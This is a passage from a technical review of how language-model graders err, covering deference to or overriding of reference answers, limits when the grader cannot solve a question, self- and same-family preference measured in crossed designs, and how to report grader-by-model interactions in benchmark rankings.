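The claim does not hold for capability in general. On the same test, the gap was 28.9 points for Qwen-3-30B and 7.2 for its reasoning version. GPT-5's gap was at most 2.8 points across all datasets and both kinds of swap, while GPT-4o's reached 48.7. Training a model to reason doesn't always make the gap small, though, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model still had a gap of 40.0 points on SciQ.

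When GPT-4o, an older model, had to write out its reasoning before the verdict, its SciQ gap fell from 22.0 to 17.8 points for plausible swaps but rose from 48.7 to 66.2 for random ones. Lee, Hwang and colleagues read 50 cases in which the reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and in every case the model had used its own knowledge to overrule the reference. An explicit instruction to judge only by the reference, even if it differed from the model's knowledge, reduced the random-swap gap to 34.1 points. The instruction is easy to add, but a grader that receives it still needs testing.

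### References that match the grader's belief

A grader's belief here means the answer it gives when shown only the question. If conflict with this belief causes the errors, a false reference that matches the belief should cause none. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this on questions where a grader's own answer differed from the original reference, using the grader's answer as the swapped reference. The gap on NQ-Open fell to nearly zero. They infer that graders can follow the procedure and fail only when the reference contradicts their belief.

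The result supports this less strongly than it seems. On these questions, the original reference is the one that contradicts the grader. If every contradiction caused errors, graders would have done worse with the original references, making the gap negative. A gap near zero suggests they handled both references about equally well.

The graders' beliefs were probably weak in these cases. They had answered the questions wrong, and some of their answers differed only slightly from the key, such as "secularism" instead of "separationism". Other results also suggest that the strength of the belief matters. Gaps were larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, and when the swapped reference named a famous person instead of an obscure one.

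### Evidence from newer graders

All thirteen graders are now much less capable than the best models, and the evidence on newer graders is less direct. *Task Matters* (2025) found in a small set of human-checked examples that GPT-4o tended to favour its own knowledge when a gold answer contradicted it. It suggests that this bias may be worse in stronger models, because GPT-5.2 knew the most test facts and lost the most accuracy on questions about its own knowledge when the context contradicted what it knew. But a model misled by conflicting context might also follow a conflicting reference more readily. GPT-5's results in the swap test are more direct evidence, and they suggest that the bias may not be worse in stronger models.

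*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) used graders from 2026 on a related task. Nine models turned short database entries about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences, and graders scored the sentences from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the entries. Some entries were true, and the researchers had made others false by swapping names, places or dates. On average, Kimi K3 scored the sentences from false entries 0.049 points lower than those from true entries, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the same sentences 0.177 points lower.

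DeepSeek, which gave the larger penalty, was the less accurate grader. Its weighted kappa against human scores on a held-out sample was 0.350, compared with 0.711 for Kimi. Its penalty would have looked like evidence that the nine models resist false input. Even Kimi's small penalty may come from the grader. On sentences that people had also scored, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true entries but only 0.16 for false ones. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the penalty. It can't simply be subtracted from the penalty, because the human-scored sample contained more difficult cases than the full set, but it shows that grader bias could produce an effect this small.

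These results don't show how a current frontier grader treats a false key. Most entries were about obscure local facts, and neither grader could reliably tell the false ones from the true ones, so there was often little conflict between the key and what the grader knew. Anyone relying on a newer grader should run the swapped-reference test on it.

### When overriding the reference is an error

Whether a grader should ever override the reference depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure agreement with the reference, as with questions about fictional worlds, company policies or what a particular document says, every override is an error, even when the reference is false. If it is meant to measure truth, the reference is only evidence of the right answer, and overriding a wrong reference gives the right verdict.

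References can also be correct but incomplete, like the reference summaries described earlier. Averaging several graders' verdicts doesn't fix this, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), because the graders all mark down correct answers that the references omit.

Even if the grader is meant to measure whether answers are true, most of its overrides may be mistakes when nearly all the references are right. Suppose 1% of 10,000 references are wrong, and the grader overrides 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones. It is right in 80 overrides and wrong in 198, so only 29% of its overrides are justified. Overrides are useful for finding bad references, but they shouldn't change the score until someone has checked them.

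The grader should therefore answer two questions separately: whether the answer matches the reference, and whether the reference itself seems wrong. The first verdict determines the score, while an objection to the reference goes into a log like this one:

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Question and reference | Capital of Kazakhstan: Nur-Sultan (written in 2020) |
| Answer being graded | Astana |
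| Match with the reference | No |
| Grader's own answer to the question alone | Astana |
| Objection | The city was renamed in 2022 |
| Ruling after checking a source | Reference contradicted |
| Action | Correct the reference and regrade every model's answer |

Regrading only the answer that prompted the objection would favour the model that gave it.

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) offers a useful set of labels for the ruling. In its audit of 1,500 gold answers, a language model labeled the sentence each answer came from as supporting the answer, contradicting it or insufficient to settle it. The model labeled no sentences as contradicting, which puts the contradiction rate below about 0.2% (3/1,500) with 95% confidence, but it labeled 12.1% as insufficient. An audit like this can't detect an error in the source sentence itself, so disputed facts need an independent source.

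Some graders override a reference without any sign of it in their output. To detect this, a researcher can submit the reference as the answer and count any rejection as an override. If the grader's own answer differs in meaning from the reference, the researcher can submit that answer too and count acceptance as an override. Each check takes only one call per question and needs no swapped references.

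### Marking answers to questions the grader can't answer

Without a reference answer, the grader has to decide what is correct by itself. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) models such a grader as a hidden solver, which works out its own answer and accepts a submitted answer only if the two match. If each question has k possible answers and the grader solves a share c of the questions, it accepts a correct answer with probability c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which has probability (1 − c)/(k − 1) if its mistakes are spread evenly over the k − 1 wrong answers.

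Chen, Wei and colleagues measure grading ability by the AUC, the probability that a grader scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, with ties counting half. For a yes-or-no verdict,

AUC = ½ × (1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)).

A grader that solves 60% of four-option questions would have an AUC of ½ × (1 + 0.60 − 0.13) = 0.73. One that solves 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would have an AUC of 0.50 and could not tell correct answers from wrong ones. With free-text answers, independent mistakes almost never coincide, so the AUC approaches (1 + c)/2, where c is the share of questions the grader solves. The AUC is lower if the grader and the evaluated model tend to make the same mistakes, so the formula gives an upper limit.

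| Questions | Grader | Share solved | Predicted limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Claude Sonnet | 26.7% | 0.542 | 0.489 |
| Factual, free text | Claude Sonnet | 56.7% | 0.783 | 0.735 |
| Factual, free text | Claude Haiku | 63.3% | 0.817 | 0.634 |
| Graduate science, four options | Claude Sonnet | 62.6% | 0.751 | 0.735 |
| Graduate science, four options | Claude Haiku | 54.0% | 0.694 | 0.794 |

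Haiku exceeded the limit on graduate science, possibly because a grader can get a good AUC by recognising easy questions, which have more correct answers. Comparing answers only within the same question removes this advantage, and it lowered Sonnet's AUC on factual questions from 0.855 to the 0.735 in the table. The graduate science test had only one answer per question, so its answers couldn't be compared this way. Seeing the submitted reasoning may also have helped Haiku solve questions that it couldn't solve alone.

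Chen, Wei and colleagues also tested four models from other developers. In four of the 12 combinations of model and task, the measured AUC exceeds the limit their formula gives. None of these AUCs is corrected for question difficulty. A correction as large as Sonnet's would bring the two factual cases below the limit, but the other two remain unexplained.

The model is therefore a good reason not to use a grader on questions the grader mostly gets wrong, but it does not always hold. Chen, Wei and colleagues limit it to questions with a single answer, graded without a rubric or other evidence. Checking can be much easier than solving, as when a grader substitutes a proposed solution into an equation.

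*Do Before You Judge* (2025) gave graders their own answers as references. The graders became more accurate on questions they had answered correctly and less accurate on the rest. This makes it hard to evaluate models that may be better than the grader. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the evaluated model, no method of correcting the grader's bias can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

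### What a verified reference adds

A grader that has a reference answer can compare the two answers instead of solving the question itself. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much this helps on 755 questions about solar cells, whose answers they computed from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems answered every question. Three graders then marked the responses when given the computed key, when given the retrieved passages and any database queries, and when given neither. The table shows the graders' kappa with the true verdicts.

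| Grader | Computed key | Retrieved material | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

With the answer key, Opus accepted 0.1% of wrong answers and ranked all six systems correctly. Without the key or any other material, it accepted 11.1% of wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of correct ones. Giving Opus the retrieved material made little difference, partly because many questions were about things like a median over hundreds of papers, which can't be confirmed from eight passages or fewer. Without the key, Qwen3-14B ranked the worst system first. That system answered from memory and was right only 4.2% of the time.

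The overall share of answers marked correct would have hidden some of these errors. With the retrieved material, Opus marked 20.8% of all answers correct, close to the true 20.4%, because its wrong acceptances and wrong rejections nearly cancelled out.

Even a computed answer key needs checking. Han and colleagues found that six of their 755 answers relied on suspiciously high efficiency figures, many of them probably from cells measured under indoor light. Removing those questions hardly changed the results, but a grader that reliably follows references will also repeat any mistakes in them. GPT-5, which had the smallest gaps in the swapped-reference test, accepted 98.8% of the answers that matched a random wrong reference on SciQ.

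A reference answer also helps much less when a question has many good answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), reference answers brought 11 of 14 small decision models to between 90.3% and 93.4% accuracy on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. Those scores were statistically indistinguishable from Claude Opus's. But when one of these models, Kev-4B, graded how well answers followed precise instructions, it was right 28% of the time with a reference answer and 50% with a checklist of requirements.

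## Estimating whether a grader favours particular models

Favouritism toward some models can change a ranking, unlike leniency toward all of them. A grader might favour its own outputs (self-preference) or those of other models from its developer or model line (same-family preference). *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) defines self-preference as a model rating its own outputs above other texts that human annotators judge equally good. The requirement of equal quality makes self-preference hard to measure, because a model may give its own output a high score because the output is good.

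### Leniency, standing and interaction

Write s for the average score that grader j gives model c. It splits into four parts:

s(j,c) = μ + a(j) + b(c) + g(j,c).

Here μ is the mean over all graders and models, a(j) is grader j's leniency, b(c) is model c's standing across all graders, and g(j,c) is the grader-by-model interaction. A positive interaction means grader j scores model c higher than the grader's leniency and the model's standing would predict.

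The scores alone don't determine these parts. Adding a point to every a and subtracting a point from every b would leave all the scores unchanged. The usual solution is to require that the leniencies sum to zero, that the standings sum to zero, and that the interactions sum to zero for each grader and for each model. Then there is only one answer:

g(j,c) = s(j,c) − grader j's mean − model c's mean + μ.

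In this invented example, three developers' graders score all three developers' models out of 10:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 8.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Grader B | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| Grader C | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Grader C favours its own developer's model by 0.4 points, even though its 4.4 is the lowest score it gives and the lowest that Model C receives. Grader C is a point stricter than average and Model C is a point weaker, so we would expect a 4.0 if it showed no favouritism. The interaction is 4.4 − 5.0 − 5.0 + 6.0 = +0.4. Graders A and B also favour their own developers' models by 0.4.

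This calculation needs a fully crossed design, in which every grader scores every model on the same items. If each grader had scored only its own developer's model, we would have only the scores 8.4, 6.4 and 4.4, and could not tell a lenient grader from a strong model. If the items differed, their difficulty could distort the estimated interaction. For example, if Grader A saw Model A's answers to easy questions and Model B's answers to hard ones, it would seem to favour Model A. Mixed models, which the next section covers, can handle some missing scores, but estimating the interaction for a pairing that nobody ran always requires an assumption about that pairing.

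Even a complete table gives only relative interactions. With two graders and two models, the four interactions always have the same size, so we can't tell from them which grader is biased. If every grader overrates Model A equally, the excess is included in Model A's average score.

### Four model families grading one another

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a fully crossed design with four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A grader from each family compared answers from each of the six possible pairs of families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, giving 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 graders). No grader judged its own text, so the study measures same-family preference, not self-preference.

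An answer scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, averaged over the two orders. The two answers' scores in each comparison therefore sum to 1, so a grader's average score is 0.5 whatever its verdicts, and its four family averages always sum to 2.00. This removes leniency from the data and leaves only standing and interaction.

One way to look for bias is to take the score a grader gives its own family and subtract the average it gives the others, which yields a within-grader contrast. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other three families an average of 1.380 / 3 = 0.460, a contrast of 0.160. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others an average of 1.503 / 3 = 0.501, a contrast of −0.004. By this measure, the Qwen grader is heavily biased and the Yi grader is fair.

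But Qwen's answers also did well with the other three graders, who gave them 0.544 on average, while Yi's answers got only 0.421 from graders outside the family. The across-grader contrast, which compares different graders' support for the same family, is 0.620 − 0.544 = 0.076 for Qwen and 0.497 − 0.421 = 0.076 for Yi, so the two graders favour their own families equally.

| Family | Support from its own grader | From the other graders | Within-grader contrast | Across-grader contrast |
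|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

(Llama's last figure comes from unrounded averages.)

The additive model explains the difference. A grader's interactions sum to zero, so if its interaction with its own family is g, its interactions with the other three average −g/3, and the gap between them is 4g/3. The within-grader contrast compares different families, so it also includes the gap in their standing:

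within-grader contrast = 4/3 × (b + g)

across-grader contrast = 4/3 × g.

Qwen's standing of +0.063 adds 0.084 to its within-grader contrast, while Yi's standing of −0.060 subtracts 0.080. Across the four families, the within-grader contrast correlated at 0.95 with a separate estimate of how strong each family's answers were, so it mostly measured quality. Both contrasts average 0.067 over the families because the standings cancel out. The within-grader contrast therefore gives the right overall size of the favouritism but is wrong about which graders show it.

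The across-grader contrast works here only because every comparison splits one point between the models, so no grader can be lenient overall. With ordinary ratings, the contrast also reflects how lenient or harsh each grader is. In the invented table, Grader C gives Model C 4.4 and the other graders give it 5.3 on average, so the contrast is −0.9 even though Grader C favours Model C. For ratings, the formula that subtracts both means is the safe choice.

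### How solid the same-family effect is

Overall, graders gave their own families 0.551 and other families 0.483, a difference of 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). Awuni and colleagues found almost the same difference, 0.066, when they repeated part of the study with smaller graders at full numerical precision.

To check whether better answers explain the effect, they asked people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, of which 248 were usable in the analysis. The same-family coefficient, measured in log-odds, was 0.370 before they added the human verdicts to the regression and 0.382 afterwards. The annotators agreed only moderately (kappa 0.482), so their verdicts are a noisy measure of quality and couldn't have accounted for all of a real quality effect. But the verdicts helped predict the graders' choices, so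 they should have accounted for some of it, and the coefficient didn't fall.

Familiarity is a better candidate. These graders assigned text from their own family about twice the probability per token that they assigned text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this probability to the regression, the same-family coefficient fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. This shows that much of the preference goes along with how probable the grader finds the text, which researchers can measure, but not that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. Something else might make same-family text both more predictable and more appealing, and coefficients in this type of regression can shift when a variable is added even if that variable explains none of the preference.

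The graders were also very sensitive to order, and swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. Randomness alone can't explain that rate, because a grader that independently picks its preferred answer with probability p each time reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. Each reversed pair counts as a tie, which cancels the order effect but also erases any family preference in that pair. In the pairs where the verdict held, the family preference was 0.211. The graders contribute unequally to that figure, since Gemma reversed 78.8% of its verdicts and Qwen 42.1%, so it isn't a corrected estimate.

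The 0.067 figure may not apply to other graders. It depends on which graders are in the panel, and leaving out the Qwen grader lowers it to 0.037. The graders are also old and weak. As a panel, they matched the human consensus on 57.1% of pairs, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%.

### When a preference is warranted

An interaction is a disagreement between graders, and the grader that stands out may be the one that is right. If all graders recognise that a model's answers are good, that quality is reflected in the model's standing. But suppose only models from one family can solve a certain kind of physics problem. A grader from that family will accept the family's correct answers, and the rest of the panel will reject them. This looks exactly like favouritism, even though the other graders made the errors. The hidden-solver model from the previous section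 predicts both this pattern and the harmful version, in which the grader and a model from its family share a mistake.

Separating the two requires a standard of quality from outside the panel. Researchers have used verifiable answers, human scores and pairs of answers matched for quality.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, 2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, it was right 96.57% of the time. When its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time.

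Both figures can be true because they have different denominators. Suppose a grader always picks its own answer without reading either one, and its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs. Then 96% of its preferences are warranted, but it also prefers its own answer every time that answer is wrong. The 96.57% therefore reflects Qwen's ability at mathematics more than its grading. A report on self-preference should state how often a grader picks its own answer when that answer is right and how often it does so when that answer is wrong.

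Even the 86% is not clearly self-preference. A model that got a question wrong is likely to misjudge other people's answers to it as well. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the grader's wrong answer for another model's wrong answer to the same question. Any preference for the substitute can't be self-preference. These are some of their results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, with the middle column worked out from the other two:

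| Grader | Preference for its own wrong answer | For another model's wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this control. That average combines graders with a large excess and graders with a negative one, so it doesn't show that self-preference is negligible. On MMLU, seven of the 11 graders had a statistically significant excess. The control may also remove too much, because it subtracts same-family preference too if a substitute answer comes from the grader's own family.

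The two studies found different effects from having graders reason before giving a verdict. Chen and colleagues found that graders preferred their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues, who applied the control, found that reasoning helped some graders but made the Qwen models' excess larger.

**Human scores.** Most outputs can't be checked by a program. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the measure of quality. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded one another's answers on six criteria, and three trained annotators rated every answer too. The regression was

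grader's score = constant + leniency + β × human score + γ × (1 if the answer is the grader's own) + λ × (1 if it comes from another model in the family) + adjustment for the criterion.

The coefficient β allows a grader to respond more or less strongly to quality than people do. Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25, and people give both the grader's own answer and a rival's a score of 0.5. The grader would then give the rival's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65.

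GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. GPT and Claude graders also overrated other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral graders didn't. The effects were small, but nearly all average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. A gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias.

Noise in the human scores could produce effects of this size. When quality is measured with error, the regression corrects for only part of the differences in quality, and the rest is included in γ. If the human scores have reliability ρ and the grader's own answers really are better by D, the spurious part of γ is about β(1 − ρ)D. With β = 0.8, ρ = 0.5 and D = 0.05, that is 0.02. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low (0.28), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. But noise would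 make only strong models look biased. GPT-3.5 Turbo was not strong, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also overrated its weaker relatives. So noise may inflate some of these estimates, but it is unlikely to explain them all.

**Equal-quality pairs.** If two answers are equally good, a grader has no good reason to consistently prefer one. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and had two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each answer out of 10. They treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones, seeing each pair in both orders. They measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

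Eight models preferred their own answers, nine preferred other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%.

This test compares a grader's support for its own answers with its support for other models' answers, so its weakness is that it depends on the matching having removed every difference in appeal. GPT-5 and Gemini did the matching, and their division into equal and unequal pairs agreed with human experts' on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult set. If LongCat's answers have some quality that most graders like but GPT-5 and Gemini don't reward, LongCat will look biased. Having the other 19 models judge the same pairs would show whether this is the case. If they also choose LongCat's answers about 74% of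 the time, the answers are more appealing than their scores suggest.

### A model's own text or any model's text

A model that appears to prefer its own text may instead prefer model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) checks this by reanalysing an experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five models wrote descriptions of products, scientific papers and films, and each model then chose between each description and a human-written one. Every model favoured model-written text. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time.

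After allowing for leniency and standing, the models chose their own descriptions 1.9 percentage points more often than expected (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). In four of 15 cases, the model that favoured a set of descriptions most had also written it, compared with three expected by chance. The study had a 97% chance of detecting a 5-point effect, but its results don't rule out one below about 4 points. All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and declares this interest.

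The reanalysis shows how easily a large dataset can make an interaction look certain. A regression on individual choices put the own-model effect 3.9 standard errors from zero, but it treated chance in those choices as the only source of noise. The pairings of writer and chooser also differed from the additive prediction for many other reasons. In one pairing, for example, GPT-3.5's choices moved from 54% to 70% between runs as it gave more unusable replies. To test whether the own-model effect stood out from this other variation, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as each writer's "own" in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave an effect at least as large as the real one (p = 0.14).

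More choices don't help much against this kind of noise. If σ is its standard deviation, p the typical share of choices, n the number of choices per pairing and k the number of models, the standard error of the own-model effect is

√((σ² + p(1 − p)/n) / (k − 1)).

With σ = 0.037 and p = 0.7, five models and 200 choices per pairing give a standard error of 0.025. Using eight models would reduce it to 0.019, as would making unlimited choices per pairing with five models. Researchers should therefore prioritise adding models over collecting more choices, and include several models from each developer to distinguish own-model effects from same-family effects.

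This result is hard to reconcile with the 0.067 that Awuni and colleagues found. One would expect a grader to favour its own text at least as much as its relatives', yet Żatuchin's upper limit is lower than their estimate. The choice of graders doesn't explain the discrepancy, since both studies used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Order effects don't explain it either, since they diluted both results. The difference in tasks may matter. Żatuchin's models chose between a human's and a model's description of the same facts, so a shared preference for model text could have hidden any preference among models, whereas Awuni and colleagues compared models' answers with one another. Awuni and colleagues' evidence is also weaker than their main test (p = 0.0002) suggests, because shuffling the family labels gave p = 0.038, though with only four families that test could hardly have given a much smaller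 value.

A crossed panel can't detect a taste that all its graders share. Such a taste raises the standing of every model-written text, and only human judgments or some other outside standard can reveal it. This matters whenever a grader compares models with people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as the staff. A November report, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

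That preference is unwarranted by Epoch's standard, and the models that show it are far more capable than those in any of the crossed studies. It may not be self-preference, because a model that favours all model-written text would behave the same way. Asking each model to compare a different model's output with the same human work would distinguish the two explanations. Until someone runs that test, the finding is a good reason not to let a model decide whether it has outperformed a person, but weak evidence that it would grade a rival model unfairly.

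The evidence supports measuring the interaction for each grader rather than assuming it. Some graders favour their own text or their family's by several points, and some do the opposite. Larger and more capable models tend to favour their own answers more, and Roytburg and colleagues still found the trend with size after applying their control. But there are exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the strongest preference for other models' answers among the 20 models that Yang and colleagues tested.

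### Error rates that differ by model

Favouritism is only one way for a grader to make different mistakes on different models. It may misread one model's formatting, or miss the confident errors of another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that high agreement with human labels can hide differences in scores, and agreement that is high on average can even hide a wrong ranking. In this invented example, a grader marks 1,000 answers from each of two models:

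| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 700 | 650 |
| Correct answers rejected | 35 (5%) | 13 (2%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 3 (1%) | 42 (12%) |
| Agreement with the gold labels | 96.2% | 94.5% |
| Pass rate from the grader | 66.8% | 67.9% |

The grader is right about 95% of the time on both models, but it ranks the worse one higher. The net error, meaning wrong acceptances minus wrong rejections, determines how far the grader shifts each model's score. It is −3.2 points for Model A and +2.9 for Model B, so the comparison shifts by 6.1 points, which is more than the true gap of 5. With 95% agreement on each model, the net error can be anywhere from −5 to +5 points, so a comparison could be off by as much as 10.

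Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates leaves them in the wrong order, because the Rogan–Gladen formula then applies the same increasing function to every score. Pooled over both models, the grader rejects 3.6% of correct answers and accepts 6.9% of wrong ones. With these rates, the formula gives 66.9% for Model A and 68.1% for Model B. With each model's own error rates, it returns the true 70% and 65%. The method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) can also use different error rates for different groups of outputs.

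The labelled sample therefore has to include enough outputs from every model in the comparison. With 200 random outputs labelled from each model, the 6.1-point shift in the example would have a margin of error of about 4.2 points. That is just precise enough to put the models back in the right order. Closer comparisons need many more labels, since halving the margin takes four times as many.

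## Reporting results when the grader and the evaluated model interact

A single average score for each model hides any grader-by-model interaction. In this invented example, two graders score two models' answers to the same 400 questions:

| | Model X | Model Y | Mean | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.75 | +0.10 |
| Grader B | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.665 | −0.03 |
| Mean | 0.725 | 0.69 | 0.7075 | +0.035 |

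A leaderboard based on the means would put Model X first, and its readers would never learn that Grader B puts Model Y first.

Two common measures of this disagreement give different numbers. The difference of differences is 0.10 − (−0.03) = 0.13. The formula that subtracts both means gives 0.80 − 0.75 − 0.725 + 0.7075 = 0.0325 for Grader A and Model X. In a two-by-two table, the interactions in all four cells have the same magnitude, two positive and two negative, so the difference of differences is four times as large. A report should state which measure it uses, or readers may take 0.0325 for the whole disagreement.

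### What to publish with a ranking

The basic remedy is to publish the whole grader-by-model matrix with the number of items in each cell, because unreadable replies can make two cells cover different items. The report should also give each grader's leniency (here +0.0425 for A and −0.0425 for B), the interactions, and the ranking under each grader.

A grader's leniency cancels out in comparisons between models scored by the same graders, but it still affects a score reported by itself. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between graders accounted for over 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores at the default setting.

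Confidence intervals should come from resampling questions, with all four scores for each question kept together. Suppose the 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.18 for the interaction and −0.07 to 0.01 for Grader B's comparison of the two models. Model X's lead then clearly depends on the grader, but the reversal under Grader B could be due to chance. A report that claims a reversal needs an interval for each grader's comparison as well as one for the interaction.

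Readers will also want to see the results without same-family cells. If Grader A comes from Model X's developer and Grader B from Model Y's, only B's score of 0.65 for X and A's score of 0.70 for Y remain. Model Y now leads by 0.05, but that may be because Grader A is more lenient. Two cells aren't enough to tell, so the panel also needs graders from outside both developers.

The choice of grader can change model rankings a lot. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that a Gemini grader and a Claude Sonnet grader put 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, although truncated answers affected those figures. The paper recommends publishing results under more than one grader and reporting how often verdicts change over at least five reruns.

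Reruns are informative only if the provider runs the grader again instead of returning a stored reply. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), 99.8% of repeated gradings at first came back as copies of earlier replies, which made the graders look perfectly consistent. Anand noticed this by logging an identifier for every reply.

### Scores, log-odds and ranks

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. The log-odds of a pass rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 1. Here are three more invented graders:

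| | Model X | Model Y | Difference in pass rate | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader D | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.41 |
| Grader E | 0.931 | 0.900 | 0.031 | 0.41 |
| Grader F | 0.950 | 0.850 | 0.100 | 1.21 |

Graders D and E interact with the models when results are compared as pass rates but not as log-odds. Graders D and F interact with the models in log-odds but not in pass rates. All three graders rank Model X first, so the ranks show no interaction. Ranks also ignore the size of differences, so a reversal between 0.700 and 0.701 counts as much as one between 0.5 and 0.9.

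A reversal is the only interaction that a change of scale can't remove. In the first table, the log-odds differences are +0.54 for Grader A and −0.13 for Grader B, and the two graders would still disagree about the order on any other scale that keeps higher scores higher.

Ratings from 1 to 10 raise the same problem, because the step from 5 to 6 may not mean the same as the step from 9 to 10. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, handles this with an ordered logistic regression. The regression assumes that each rating reflects a hidden continuous score, which estimated cut-points divide into ten grades. The researcher adds terms for the grader, the evaluated model and their interaction on the hidden scale, then simulates ratings from the fitted regression to estimate the size of the interaction in rating points.

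Dubois and colleagues also suggest deciding in advance which effects are too small to matter, and mention a common range of about ±0.18 in log-odds. That is roughly 4.5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%, but only about 0.9 points at 95%. Since 4.5 points is more than many leaderboard gaps, the range should depend on the comparison being made.

The main scale for reporting the interaction should match the decision the results will inform. Someone choosing a model by its pass rate needs the interaction in percentage points, while log-odds are better for checking whether a grader applies a stricter standard to one model. If the report includes the full matrix of pass rates, readers can calculate either.

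### Fixed and random grader effects

A regression can model graders as fixed effects, which describe only the graders in the study, or as random effects, which treat those graders as a sample from a larger population. With random effects, the regression estimates the population's average and how much its members differ. Fixed effects are suitable for a benchmark that always uses the same three graders, but a claim that "language models favour their own outputs" needs random effects because it is about a population.

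Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that the choice can change a study's conclusion. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. Each model then rated all 300 selections three times on a scale from 1 to 7. The ingredients were ready-made sentences, so a model's writing style couldn't influence the ratings.

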